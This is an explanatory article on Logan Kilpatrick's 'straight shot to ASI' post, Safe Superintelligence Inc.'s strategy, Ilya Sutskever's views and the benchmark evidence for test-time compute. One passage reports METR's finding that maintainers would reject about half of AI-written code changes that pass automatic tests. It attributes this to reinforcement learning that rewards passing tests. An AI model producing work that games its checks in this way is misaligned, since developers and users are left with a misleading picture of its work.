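# Logan Kilpatrick's "straight shot to ASI" post and the reactions to it

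## What Kilpatrick wrote, and when

On Monday 30 December 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, wrote on X that a "straight shot" to artificial superintelligence was looking more probable by the month. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in all or nearly all areas. A straight shot means building it as a company's first product, without releasing anything before it. The phrase came from Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-founded in June 2024 to build ASI this way. Kilpatrick cited the recent success of "test-time compute", the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. Ten days earlier OpenAI had announced o3, a model that relies heavily on test-time compute, with early benchmark results that AINews' *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress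 in ARC-AGI* (2024) called "breathtaking".

Kilpatrick's post dates from 30 December 2024, but later accounts often put it in January 2025, probably because most of the discussion came after New Year. Business Insider reported it on 31 December, according to the aggregator entry *A top Google product leader thinks a new approach to AI could...* (Best of AI, 2024). Windows Central's *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"* embeds the first post with its December date but refers to 2024 as "last year". A blog post, *Google Exec* (2025), retold the story as late as 14 January. The earlier date matters mainly because it shows how new the evidence was, since the public could not yet use o3 on 30 December.

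Kilpatrick had by then spent about two years helping programmers build on models that others had developed. He joined OpenAI in early December 2022, on the day ChatGPT reached a million users, according to Humanloop's *What is beyond OpenAI?*. He became its head of developer relations. He moved to Google in 2024 as a senior product manager for AI Studio, a free web tool. Developers use it to test Google's Gemini models, get the keys that let their own software call those models, and build apps, according to Rijo's *Explaining AI Studio* (2026). In 2026 he works at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and leads AI Studio and the Gemini API, the interface that outside software uses to reach the models. He still talks about products in Sequoia Capital's interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, where he discusses the "harness", the software around a model that lets it act as an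 agent, and using one harness across Search, the Gemini app and AI Studio.

Kilpatrick's career affects how much weight to give his post. The post was a well-placed person's impression, and it cited no experiment, benchmark score or internal Google result. He may have seen unreleased work (Google had released a first, tentative reasoning model of its own that same month), but he didn't cite any. On the other hand, his job gave him good reason to believe the opposite of what he wrote. People who work on getting models to developers tend to think that this is how AI companies win, and Kilpatrick admitted that he had thought so too. That makes his change of mind somewhat more interesting than the same words would have been from an investor in SSI.

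### The thread in order

The first post reads in full, "Straight shot to ASI is looking more and more probable by the month… this ...". The last words refer to a running joke about what led Ilya Sutskever to break with OpenAI's leadership.

Kilpatrick then described SSI's plan to go directly to ASI, with no intermediate products or model releases. He had considered this "unlikely to work" because a company that gets "the flywheel spinning" on models and products can build "a real moat". The flywheel is the loop in which a product brings in users, who bring revenue and feedback that go into improving the product. The moat is the resulting lead, which rivals struggle to copy. SSI would have neither because it would have nothing to sell.

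He then wrote that the success so far of scaling test-time compute was a "good indication" that the direct path might work after all. This was the only evidence he offered for the claim in his first line.

Kilpatrick ended the thread by turning from ASI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. "We are still going to get AGI", he wrote. He said the consensus four years earlier had been that AGI would be an "inflection point moment in history", but he now expected it to "just look a lot like a product release", with many iterations and similar products from competitors soon after. He added that this was "likely the best outcome for humanity" and that he was happy about it.

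In a reply to a user, which Business Insider reported and Windows Central did not, Kilpatrick wrote that he was "more bullish on iterating" but that the straight shot "just might work". Iterating here means releasing a series of improving models and learning from how people use them, as Google and OpenAI do. Kilpatrick still preferred this approach, although the headlines presented him as a convert to the straight shot. He had moved from thinking SSI's plan unlikely to thinking it possible.

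### What the terms cover

For most of the preceding years, "scaling" had meant scaling pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Scaling it means using a bigger model, more data and more computation. Test-time compute, also called inference scaling, means letting a finished model do more work on each question, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on 19 December, described a new "dominant narrative" in which model scaling was dead and inference scaling was the way forward.

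That mood helps explain why results from test-time compute could change someone's mind about superintelligence. According to reports in late 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all struggling to build better models because they lacked high-quality training material. Windows Central places Kilpatrick's remarks in the context of those reports and of the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "there's no wall". Test-time compute mattered to anyone who feared that pre-training had stalled, because it offered a second way to turn computation into ability. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, gives a fair idea of how people took it. The post treats o1 and o3, OpenAI's first two reasoning models, as signs of a new paradigm in which more computation at run time "reliably improves model performance".

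AGI and ASI are much looser terms, and even people at Google use them differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, set a high bar for AGI at Google's I/O conference in 2025. In VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance and declares Google will build the first AGI*, he ties the term to whatever the human brain "as an architecture" can do, and says current systems are too inconsistent to count as fully general. A 2026 report from Google DeepMind sets a lower bar. According to i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, the report takes AGI to be a system about as smart as a median human, and ASI to be one that outperforms entire organisations of experts. An OpenAI employee set the bar for AGI lower still in late 2024, when he or she thought the company had already reached it because o1 was "better than most humans at most tasks".

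Kilpatrick did not say which of these he meant, and his last prediction depends on it. An AI at the level of a median person could plausibly arrive as just another model release and still be far from ASI. An AI that can do whatever any human brain can do would already be most of the way to ASI, and it is harder to imagine that arriving as an ordinary release.

### The argument step by step

Kilpatrick was writing a few sentences for X, so any reconstruction has to fill something in. The following stays close to his words:

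1. SSI intends to build ASI with no products and no model releases before it.
2. Companies that do release models and products get a flywheel going and build a moat.
3. A company that forgoes both will therefore probably fail. (This was his earlier view.)
4. Scaling test-time compute has succeeded so far.
5. That success is a good indication that continued scaling can lead all the way to ASI.
6. So SSI's straight shot is more probable than he had thought, and its chances look better each month.

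Nobody disputes the first step, which is the company's own announcement. The fourth was also fairly safe at the end of 2024, at least for problems in mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. Step 5 carries most of the risk. It extrapolates from results on human-written tests to a system that did not yet exist. The public record behind "by the month" was also less than four months long, since OpenAI released its first preview of o1 in September 2024.

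The argument has a second weakness, which would remain even if step 5 were true. Kilpatrick originally objected to SSI on commercial grounds, doubting that a company with no customers could keep up with companies that had them. The evidence that changed his mind is technical, and it is available to everyone, including the companies with customers. Steps 4 and 5 therefore do not answer steps 2 and 3.

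One can repair the argument by assuming that the path to ASI is short and requires only more computation, not new discoveries. SSI would then have to survive without revenue for a few years instead of a few decades, and a rival's moat would have less time to matter. User feedback might also be less important if the gains came from longer reasoning on problems with checkable answers. SSI would still need to be able to pay for all the scaling with investors' money, which Kilpatrick did not discuss.

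But if ASI takes only more computation, that also favors the companies that can buy the most of it, which in 2024 meant companies like Google. The success of test-time compute was therefore better evidence that somebody would reach ASI than that SSI would get there first. The reply to the user makes sense in this light, because someone can be impressed by o3, think everybody is more likely to reach ASI, and still be more bullish on iterating.

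### Two meanings of "straight shot"

Much of the confusion comes from Kilpatrick using "straight shot to ASI" to mean two different things. One is a company strategy of selling and releasing nothing until there is a superintelligence. The other is a technical forecast that scaling methods that already work will lead to superintelligence without any new idea.

The forecast could come true without the strategy playing any part, for example if a lab released a new model every two months and reached ASI by scaling. The strategy could also succeed even if the forecast was wrong, for example if SSI worked in silence for ten years and then reached ASI through a discovery unrelated to test-time compute.

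Most of Kilpatrick's sentences concern either the strategy or the forecast. His description of SSI concerns the strategy, as do the flywheel, the moat and the later contrast with iterating. The sentence on test-time compute concerns the forecast. So does "This is what Ilya saw", since it hints that Sutskever had noticed something about the technology. The opening line fits both readings. The prediction about AGI doesn't support the strategy and, if anything, counts against it. It describes a market full of similar AGI products, each followed by the next iteration. The companies releasing products were building that market, and SSI had chosen to stay out of it.

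Some coverage added a third meaning. Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider story says Kilpatrick suggested that a direct approach could bypass intermediate milestones such as AGI, and *Google Exec* also describes aiming for ASI without focusing on such milestones. That is hard to reconcile with Kilpatrick's statement that "We are still going to get AGI". It also misdescribes SSI's plan, which skips releases but not levels of ability. A system on its way to far surpassing people would presumably match them at some point, even if nobody outside the laboratory saw it.

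The claim is hard to test on either of the two main readings, because "more and more probable" gives a direction but no probability. Someone whose estimate had risen from 1 to 3 per cent over the autumn could have written it honestly, and so could someone whose estimate had risen from 50 to 80. The reply narrows the range a little. If the question is which route gets to ASI first, and Kilpatrick was more bullish on iterating, then he gave the straight shot less than an even chance. That applies only to the strategy, and there is no comparable hint for the forecast. "By the month" describes how quickly his opinion had been moving, and he named no year by which ASI should exist.

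## Sutskever's plan and what he may have seen

When Kilpatrick borrowed SSI's phrase, the company had published only a few paragraphs about its plan. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever announced the company on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. (Business Insider's story about Kilpatrick puts the founding in May, when Sutskever left OpenAI.) On the day of the announcement, Sutskever promised on X to pursue safe superintelligence "in a straight shot, with one focus, one goal, and one product". On the company's website, Safe Superintelligence, the founders describe "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab", whose one product is a safe superintelligence.

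The founders say their focus spares them "product cycles" and their business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". A company with customers has to ship on schedule, support its existing users and respond to rivals' launches. These demands take up researchers' time and give managers a reason to cut safety testing short. A lab without products can hold a model back for another year without losing sales.

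GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that the founders meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", and explains that "trust and safety" is the usual name for content moderation. A company can learn how people misuse a chatbot by releasing it, but nobody would propose learning about reactor meltdowns that way, so someone who thinks of superintelligence as a reactor will see less value in early releases.

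The founders' plan included both discoveries and scaling from the beginning. On the page, they wrote of "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" and of arranging the company so that "we can scale in peace". They did not say there that scaling existing methods would be enough.

### The case for and against having nothing to sell

The most obvious objection to doing without Kilpatrick's flywheel is the loss of the money it would bring in. Sutskever answered this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). SSI had raised $3 billion by then. He argued that rivals raise more but spend much of it on inference (running finished models for customers), engineers, salespeople and product features, so the difference in what is left for research is "a lot smaller".

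Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. If those estimates are roughly right, it was spending more on experiments each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever didn't dispute the numbers, but said that other labs divide their computing power among many lines of work.

Sutskever's better argument was that it often takes little computing power to show that a new idea works. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom, on two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. These are hand-picked successes, though, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that worked at small scale but failed at large scale. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard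 only as people tested it at increasing scales, and asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from a brittle idea. Sutskever thought SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others.

He also conceded that more computing power helps anyone trying to build the best system, "especially if everyone is within the same paradigm". SSI therefore needs a method that the others lack to do without customers.

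Sutskever doubts that any AI company gets a lasting moat. So far, he said, one company makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down. He expects this to continue. That is reassuring for a lab that starts selling late, but rivals would erode SSI's own lead in the same way. They would not know how SSI had made its advance, he said, but they would know "that something different is possible, and that is information".

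Safety is another reason to release early. Patel said he could not think of any other field of engineering where people made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used the planes and the software, noticed failures and fixed them. A lab whose first release is a superintelligence skips that process for less capable systems, whose mistakes do less damage.

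SSI could reply that other companies are already doing this. People can get used to weaker systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and SSI can study whatever those companies publish about their failures. But this reply gets weaker the more original SSI's method is, because lessons about how one kind of model misbehaves may not carry over to a kind that learns differently. A company that has never had users also has no practice in dealing with misuse.

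The best argument for the plan is still that it insulates SSI from commercial pressure, but SSI's history suggests that this insulation is incomplete. SSI had no customers to satisfy, but rivals could still hire its people and investors could still get impatient. Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He refused, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and left for Meta, which gave him a lot of ready money. Later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

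The founding page sets out a plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and those two aims are in tension. A lab that leaves the market no longer competes for users, but it is still competing to build superintelligence first. A founder who believed that a rival was a few months from succeeding would be tempted to shorten the tests whether or not the lab had anything on sale.

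### Sutskever's second thoughts

Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe", Sutskever answered. He still liked being out of what he called the rat race, but he gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The practical reason was that the work might take a long time. The other was that he saw value in "the best and most powerful AI being out there impacting the world".

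He explained the second reason by comparing reading an essay about future AI with seeing the AI itself. A reader can find the essay interesting and then carry on as before, but he called watching a system do what the essay describes "incomparable". He thought that even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become, because it will differ so much from what they see every day. He predicted that when AI does start to feel powerful, the companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public will want to act. Showing people the systems is a way to bring that about. He said that over the past year he had come to value releasing AI incrementally and in advance more, and that this "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

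He also said that SSI would release its system gradually even in a straight shot, and that the only question was what it would release first. He compared the system to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would learn its skills on the job, through trial and error. This partly answers Patel's point about aeroplanes, since people would have a chance to notice failures while the system was still learning. But the system would already learn at least as well as a person, and people would not have seen a weaker version from the same lab.

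By late 2025, Sutskever had moved some way towards Kilpatrick's preference for iterating, mainly because he wanted people to see what was coming rather than for commercial reasons.

### Research or more scaling

In November 2025, Sutskever's view of the technology was almost the opposite of Kilpatrick's optimism about test-time compute. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tried things to see what worked, and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling pre-training, he said, because it reliably produced better models and so was a low-risk investment. But data is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers."

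Reasoning models did not change this. They are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, gets a score and adjusts. Sutskever agreed that companies had moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning, and that by some accounts they now used more computing power for it than for pre-training. He was unimpressed by how they used it. A model may take many thousands of steps before it gets a score, so it learns relatively little from each long attempt. "I wouldn't even call it scaling", he said, and suggested that companies ask whether they could use their computers more productively.

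His deeper complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said current models are a more extreme version of the first student, because their developers collect every competition problem ever set and generate more. He thought this could explain why models that score so well on difficult tests can introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

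Sutskever concluded that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman was 5 to 20 years away.

Sutskever, whose phrase Kilpatrick used, rejects the forecast that Kilpatrick seemed to attach to it. The founders were already calling for scientific breakthroughs in June 2024, which suggests that he held this view before the post, although he may have changed his mind in the eleven months after it, as he had about releases. A stronger reason for caution is that his view suits his company, since a lab with relatively little computing power needs ideas to matter more than computers. He would not say what his own ideas were, explaining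 that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail", so outsiders cannot judge whether his alternative is any better than the methods he criticises.

His range of five to twenty years is also hard to reconcile with the business plan. A company with patient investors could conceivably go five years without revenue, but twenty is much harder to imagine, and long timelines were the first reason he gave for abandoning the straight shot. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

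### What Ilya saw

The joke in Kilpatrick's first post goes back to November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Sutskever changed sides. The board had explained its decision in only a few vague sentences, and people online kept asking, "What did Ilya see?" That same week, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery connected with a project named Q*, which could solve school-level math problems. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, many people concluded that this was what Sutskever had seen.

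Sutskever quite likely saw early work on reasoning models. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, and he co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper from May 2023 on training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. OpenAI's published credits for o1 include him, although he had left four months before the release. In a joint announcement in July 2026, SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia went further, writing that he "spearheaded the research that led to reasoning models such as OpenAI o1" (NVIDIA, 2026). The quote comes from a paragraph promoting SSI, so "spearheaded" may be generous. OpenAI's credits are better evidence because the company had no reason to flatter a competitor.

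Sworn testimony suggests that Altman's conduct, rather than those results, caused the crisis. Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk accuses Altman of betraying their shared vision for the company. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records lawyers questioning him on 1 October 2025 about his memo on Altman's conduct, including screenshots that he confirmed he had put in it. He testified again at the trial on 11 May 2026. According to a Reuters report published in The Star as *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had collected evidence of alleged dishonesty by Altman and had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. Helen Toner, another member of the 2023 board, testified that there had been no single cause but a pattern of behaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

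If Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year by November 2023, he began no later than about the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That was half a year before *Let's Verify Step by Step* and a year before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of Q*. A research result could still have affected when the board acted or how urgent the matter felt, but it can hardly have started his distrust of Altman.

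Lawyers in a case about Altman's conduct would naturally ask about that, so the lack of testimony about a frightening discovery shows little by itself. Sutskever also told the court that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which would give him a reason to avoid damaging the company, though his testimony about Altman hardly helped it. Still, what he and Toner said under oath is much better evidence than a joke, and neither of them blamed a discovery.

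The early results may still have led Sutskever to SSI's plan, even if they had nothing to do with the crisis. On this reading of Kilpatrick's joke, he noticed early that test-time compute worked, concluded that it would lead to superintelligence, and left OpenAI to pursue that directly. His later statements do not fit this well. He told Patel that SSI's technical approach was the main thing that set it apart, and the July 2026 announcement describes two years of work on "a new research direction". If he had thought reasoning models led straight to superintelligence, he would have had good reason to stay at OpenAI, which had the models and far more computers.

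The early results may have influenced him indirectly. When arguing that a small lab can find important ideas, he mentioned o1 alongside AlexNet and the transformer, saying one could argue that its reasoning was not "the most compute-heavy thing in the world". After watching an idea that used fairly little compute change the whole industry, he might well have expected to find another. This is a guess, but it would make Kilpatrick half right, because Sutskever would have seen the same technology but taken it as a reason to look for the next idea instead of scaling that one.

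### SSI in late 2026

Sutskever has been the company's chief executive, and Levy its president, since Gross left in June 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The company is still very small. The same article counted 33 people on LinkedIn who named SSI as their employer, and a month later Globes put the staff at more than 50.

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced a "substantial" investment in SSI and access to its newest computing systems, Vera Rubin. SSI said this would multiply its computing power by ten within twelve months. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's post on X: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Levy added that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer", and that the computer had just got bigger. SSI had apparently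 found something during the age of research that it wanted to scale. It still called itself a straight-shot lab eight months after Sutskever's "maybe".

Nvidia invested after what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's research. This is the closest the research has come to an outside check, but it is a weak one because Nvidia sells the hardware SSI will use, and Globes thought Nvidia would probably recover its investment through SSI's processor purchases.

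It is unclear how much SSI has raised. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, it raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025. These add up to the $3 billion that Sutskever mentioned to Patel. Neither side disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, but 智东西 cites reports by Bloomberg and the Financial Times that put it at $5 billion. That would bring the total to about $8 billion. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) gives the same total. But 智东西 also quotes the data company PitchBook as saying that SSI had raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would make the total about $12 billion. Dina gives SSI's valuation as $32 billion. OpenAI's was $852 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune. Kilpatrick's earlier objection looks half right, because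 SSI has survived without a flywheel but the companies that have one are far larger.

In late August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model by early the following week, according to Globes. Globes also reported speculation that SSI had built a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, change as it reads, so that it keeps what it learns. That would match the continual learner Sutskever had described to Patel, and the speculation may have been based only on that description. No launch followed, and as of 14 November, FutureSearch found that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. It gave a 5 per cent chance that SSI would release any of these before the end of the year and, in a separate forecast, a 42 per cent chance that SSI would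 still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

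## Whether test-time compute supported the claim

Kilpatrick's only evidence was that scaling test-time compute had worked so far. Developers can use the extra computation in several ways, each with its own limits, so how strongly this evidence supports a claim about superintelligence depends on how the computation helps.

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let a model write more before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long on average. If it answers a hard question immediately, it can use only a few tokens' worth of calculation. If it first writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought, it can build each step on the last and correct earlier mistakes.

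Developers can also let the model try many times. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass-at-*k*. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ when the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) proposed formulas for predicting an expensive model's pass-at-*k* from the results of cheaper ones.

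But someone who asks a question wants one answer, and on average 18 of the 20 attempts are wrong. Picking one at random brings the success rate back to 10 per cent. A reliable check, such as running a program against tests, raises it to 88 per cent. Without a check, the system can return the most common answer, which works if the wrong answers are all different but fails if the model makes the same mistake six times out of 20. It can also have a second model grade the attempts, but the result then depends on how accurately that model grades.

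A model that lacks the key idea for a problem will probably lack it on every attempt, so real attempts are not independent. Even if they were, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would need about 2.3 million attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of solving the problem.

Reinforcement learning helps by raising *p* itself. The training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the model learns to check its work and abandon dead ends, which makes a long chain of thought more useful. If training raises *p* from 10 to 50 per cent, four attempts (94 per cent) do better than 20 did before. In late 2024 people used "test-time compute" to mean both the extra computation used on answers and the training that made it worthwhile.

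### The evidence in December 2024

The press had been reporting for weeks that gains from pre-training were slowing. On 13 December, at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He listed test-time compute among the things that might come next, with o1 as his example. On 19 December Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, which Kilpatrick announced on X as a first step. OpenAI announced o3 the next day.

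OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 88 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Specialists had scored about 65 per cent in their own fields, and o1 had scored 78 per cent. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored about 25 per cent, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent.

The FrontierMath result looked weaker within months. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, which few people knew until January 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The released version of o3 scored only about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, though OpenAI had probably used more computation in its own run.

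The third headline score, 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, is the most useful for judging Kilpatrick's argument, because outsiders ran the test at two levels of computation. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people, but GPT-4o had scored only 5 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times the computation.

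A factor of 172 is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling raised the score by about 1.6 percentage points. ARC Prize's published token counts show that both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how o3 chose among the attempts, and ARC Prize could only guess that a second model helped evaluate them.

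The gain was expensive. Using the later price of o3-pro, ARC Prize estimates that the low setting cost about $27 a puzzle and the high setting about $4,560. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Each additional puzzle that o3 solved at the high setting cost about $38,000. Two measurements cannot show that the same rate of gain would continue, but if it did, the last 12.5 points would take nearly eight more doublings of compute and cost about a million dollars a puzzle.

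OpenAI had also trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) shows that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025, a different model with less test-time compute available, did much worse. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

| Version of o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
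|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | no published score |
| December 2024 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | no published score |
| April 2025 release, low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |
| April 2025 release, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |

The released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the high reasoning setting, so ARC Prize left those results off its leaderboard. When both the medium and high settings solved a puzzle, the high setting used more tokens.

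Despite these results, more attempts alone could hardly have produced the jump from GPT-4o's 5 per cent. ARC Prize called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but drew a lesson almost opposite to Kilpatrick's. It argued that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced o3's scores, and that "further progress is about new ideas". It also said that o3 was not yet AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

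OpenAI's published evidence for o1 had a similar gap. It consisted mainly of charts showing accuracy rising in a straight line as computation increased, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor. Brute-force sampling with ordinary models can produce much the same line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* guesses that o1 did better than brute force, but finds little evidence for this in the numbers OpenAI shared.

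The rapid improvement from o1 to o3 was therefore better evidence for Kilpatrick's claim than the way either model's performance changed with extra computation, although better training probably accounted for much of the improvement.

### From test scores to superintelligence

Reinforcement learning of this kind and choosing among many attempts both work best where a computer can check the answer. ASI would also have to excel at tasks like running a company or judging a policy, where feedback comes late and people disagree about what it means.

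Later data fit this worry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after reasoning models on four measures of ability. On three of them, which rely heavily on mathematics and programming, performance jumped with reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

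Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, argued that the training also helps outside mathematics and code. That is plausible, since checking a step or splitting a problem into parts is useful in law and medicine too. Epoch's report neither confirms nor refutes this, because there were few suitable tests outside mathematics and code. But Brundage would have to show more than some transfer to support the claim about ASI, because a model could become much better at legal reasoning as a side effect of mathematics training and still fall well short of the best lawyers.

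The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave a better answer to the cost objection in January 2025, in a comment on the post about inference scaling and AI safety. Branwen pointed out that a lab can benefit from expensive reasoning without selling it. When a model finds the right answer after many dead ends, the lab can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model reaches the answer faster, and the lab can use its computing power on harder problems. Every later model could then use a solution that costs $4,560 to find.

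Smaller models did soon become much cheaper, whether or not this was the reason. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, the small model o4-mini at medium reasoning scored about the same as o3 at low reasoning, both on ARC-AGI-1 and on the harder puzzles. On the harder puzzles, where ARC Prize reported costs, o4-mini cost less than a fifth as much. But Gwern's loop needs a way to tell good solutions from bad ones before training on them, so it helps most where answers could already be checked.

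Test scores can also overstate how useful an AI's work is, even in programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. METR's *Notes* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests does not directly reward writing the kind of code maintainers want.

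### What 2025 and 2026 added

The strongest evidence for Kilpatrick's forecast came well after he made it. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. In November, a proof made with AI followed for the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

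No answer key could have existed for these problems, so the methods had clearly gone beyond doing well on tests. Mathematics is also the field where results are easiest to check. A model that makes progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it tries is very valuable if mathematicians and proof-checking software can find the successes, but much less so in a field where nobody can.

OpenAI's figures on its own research cover messier work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier, in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to serve models. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so some of the increase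 could come from people learning what to delegate. Even so, the agents were doing useful work outside mathematics.

It is harder to say how much of this came from reasoning, but data OpenAI published in November 2026 help to separate it from pre-training. The data give each model's log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token.

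Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, something other than pre-training must explain most of the difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The size of these scores suggests that they are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. If so, the gap is very large. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on that index and the best reasoning models about 14. At the rate for non-reasoning models, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

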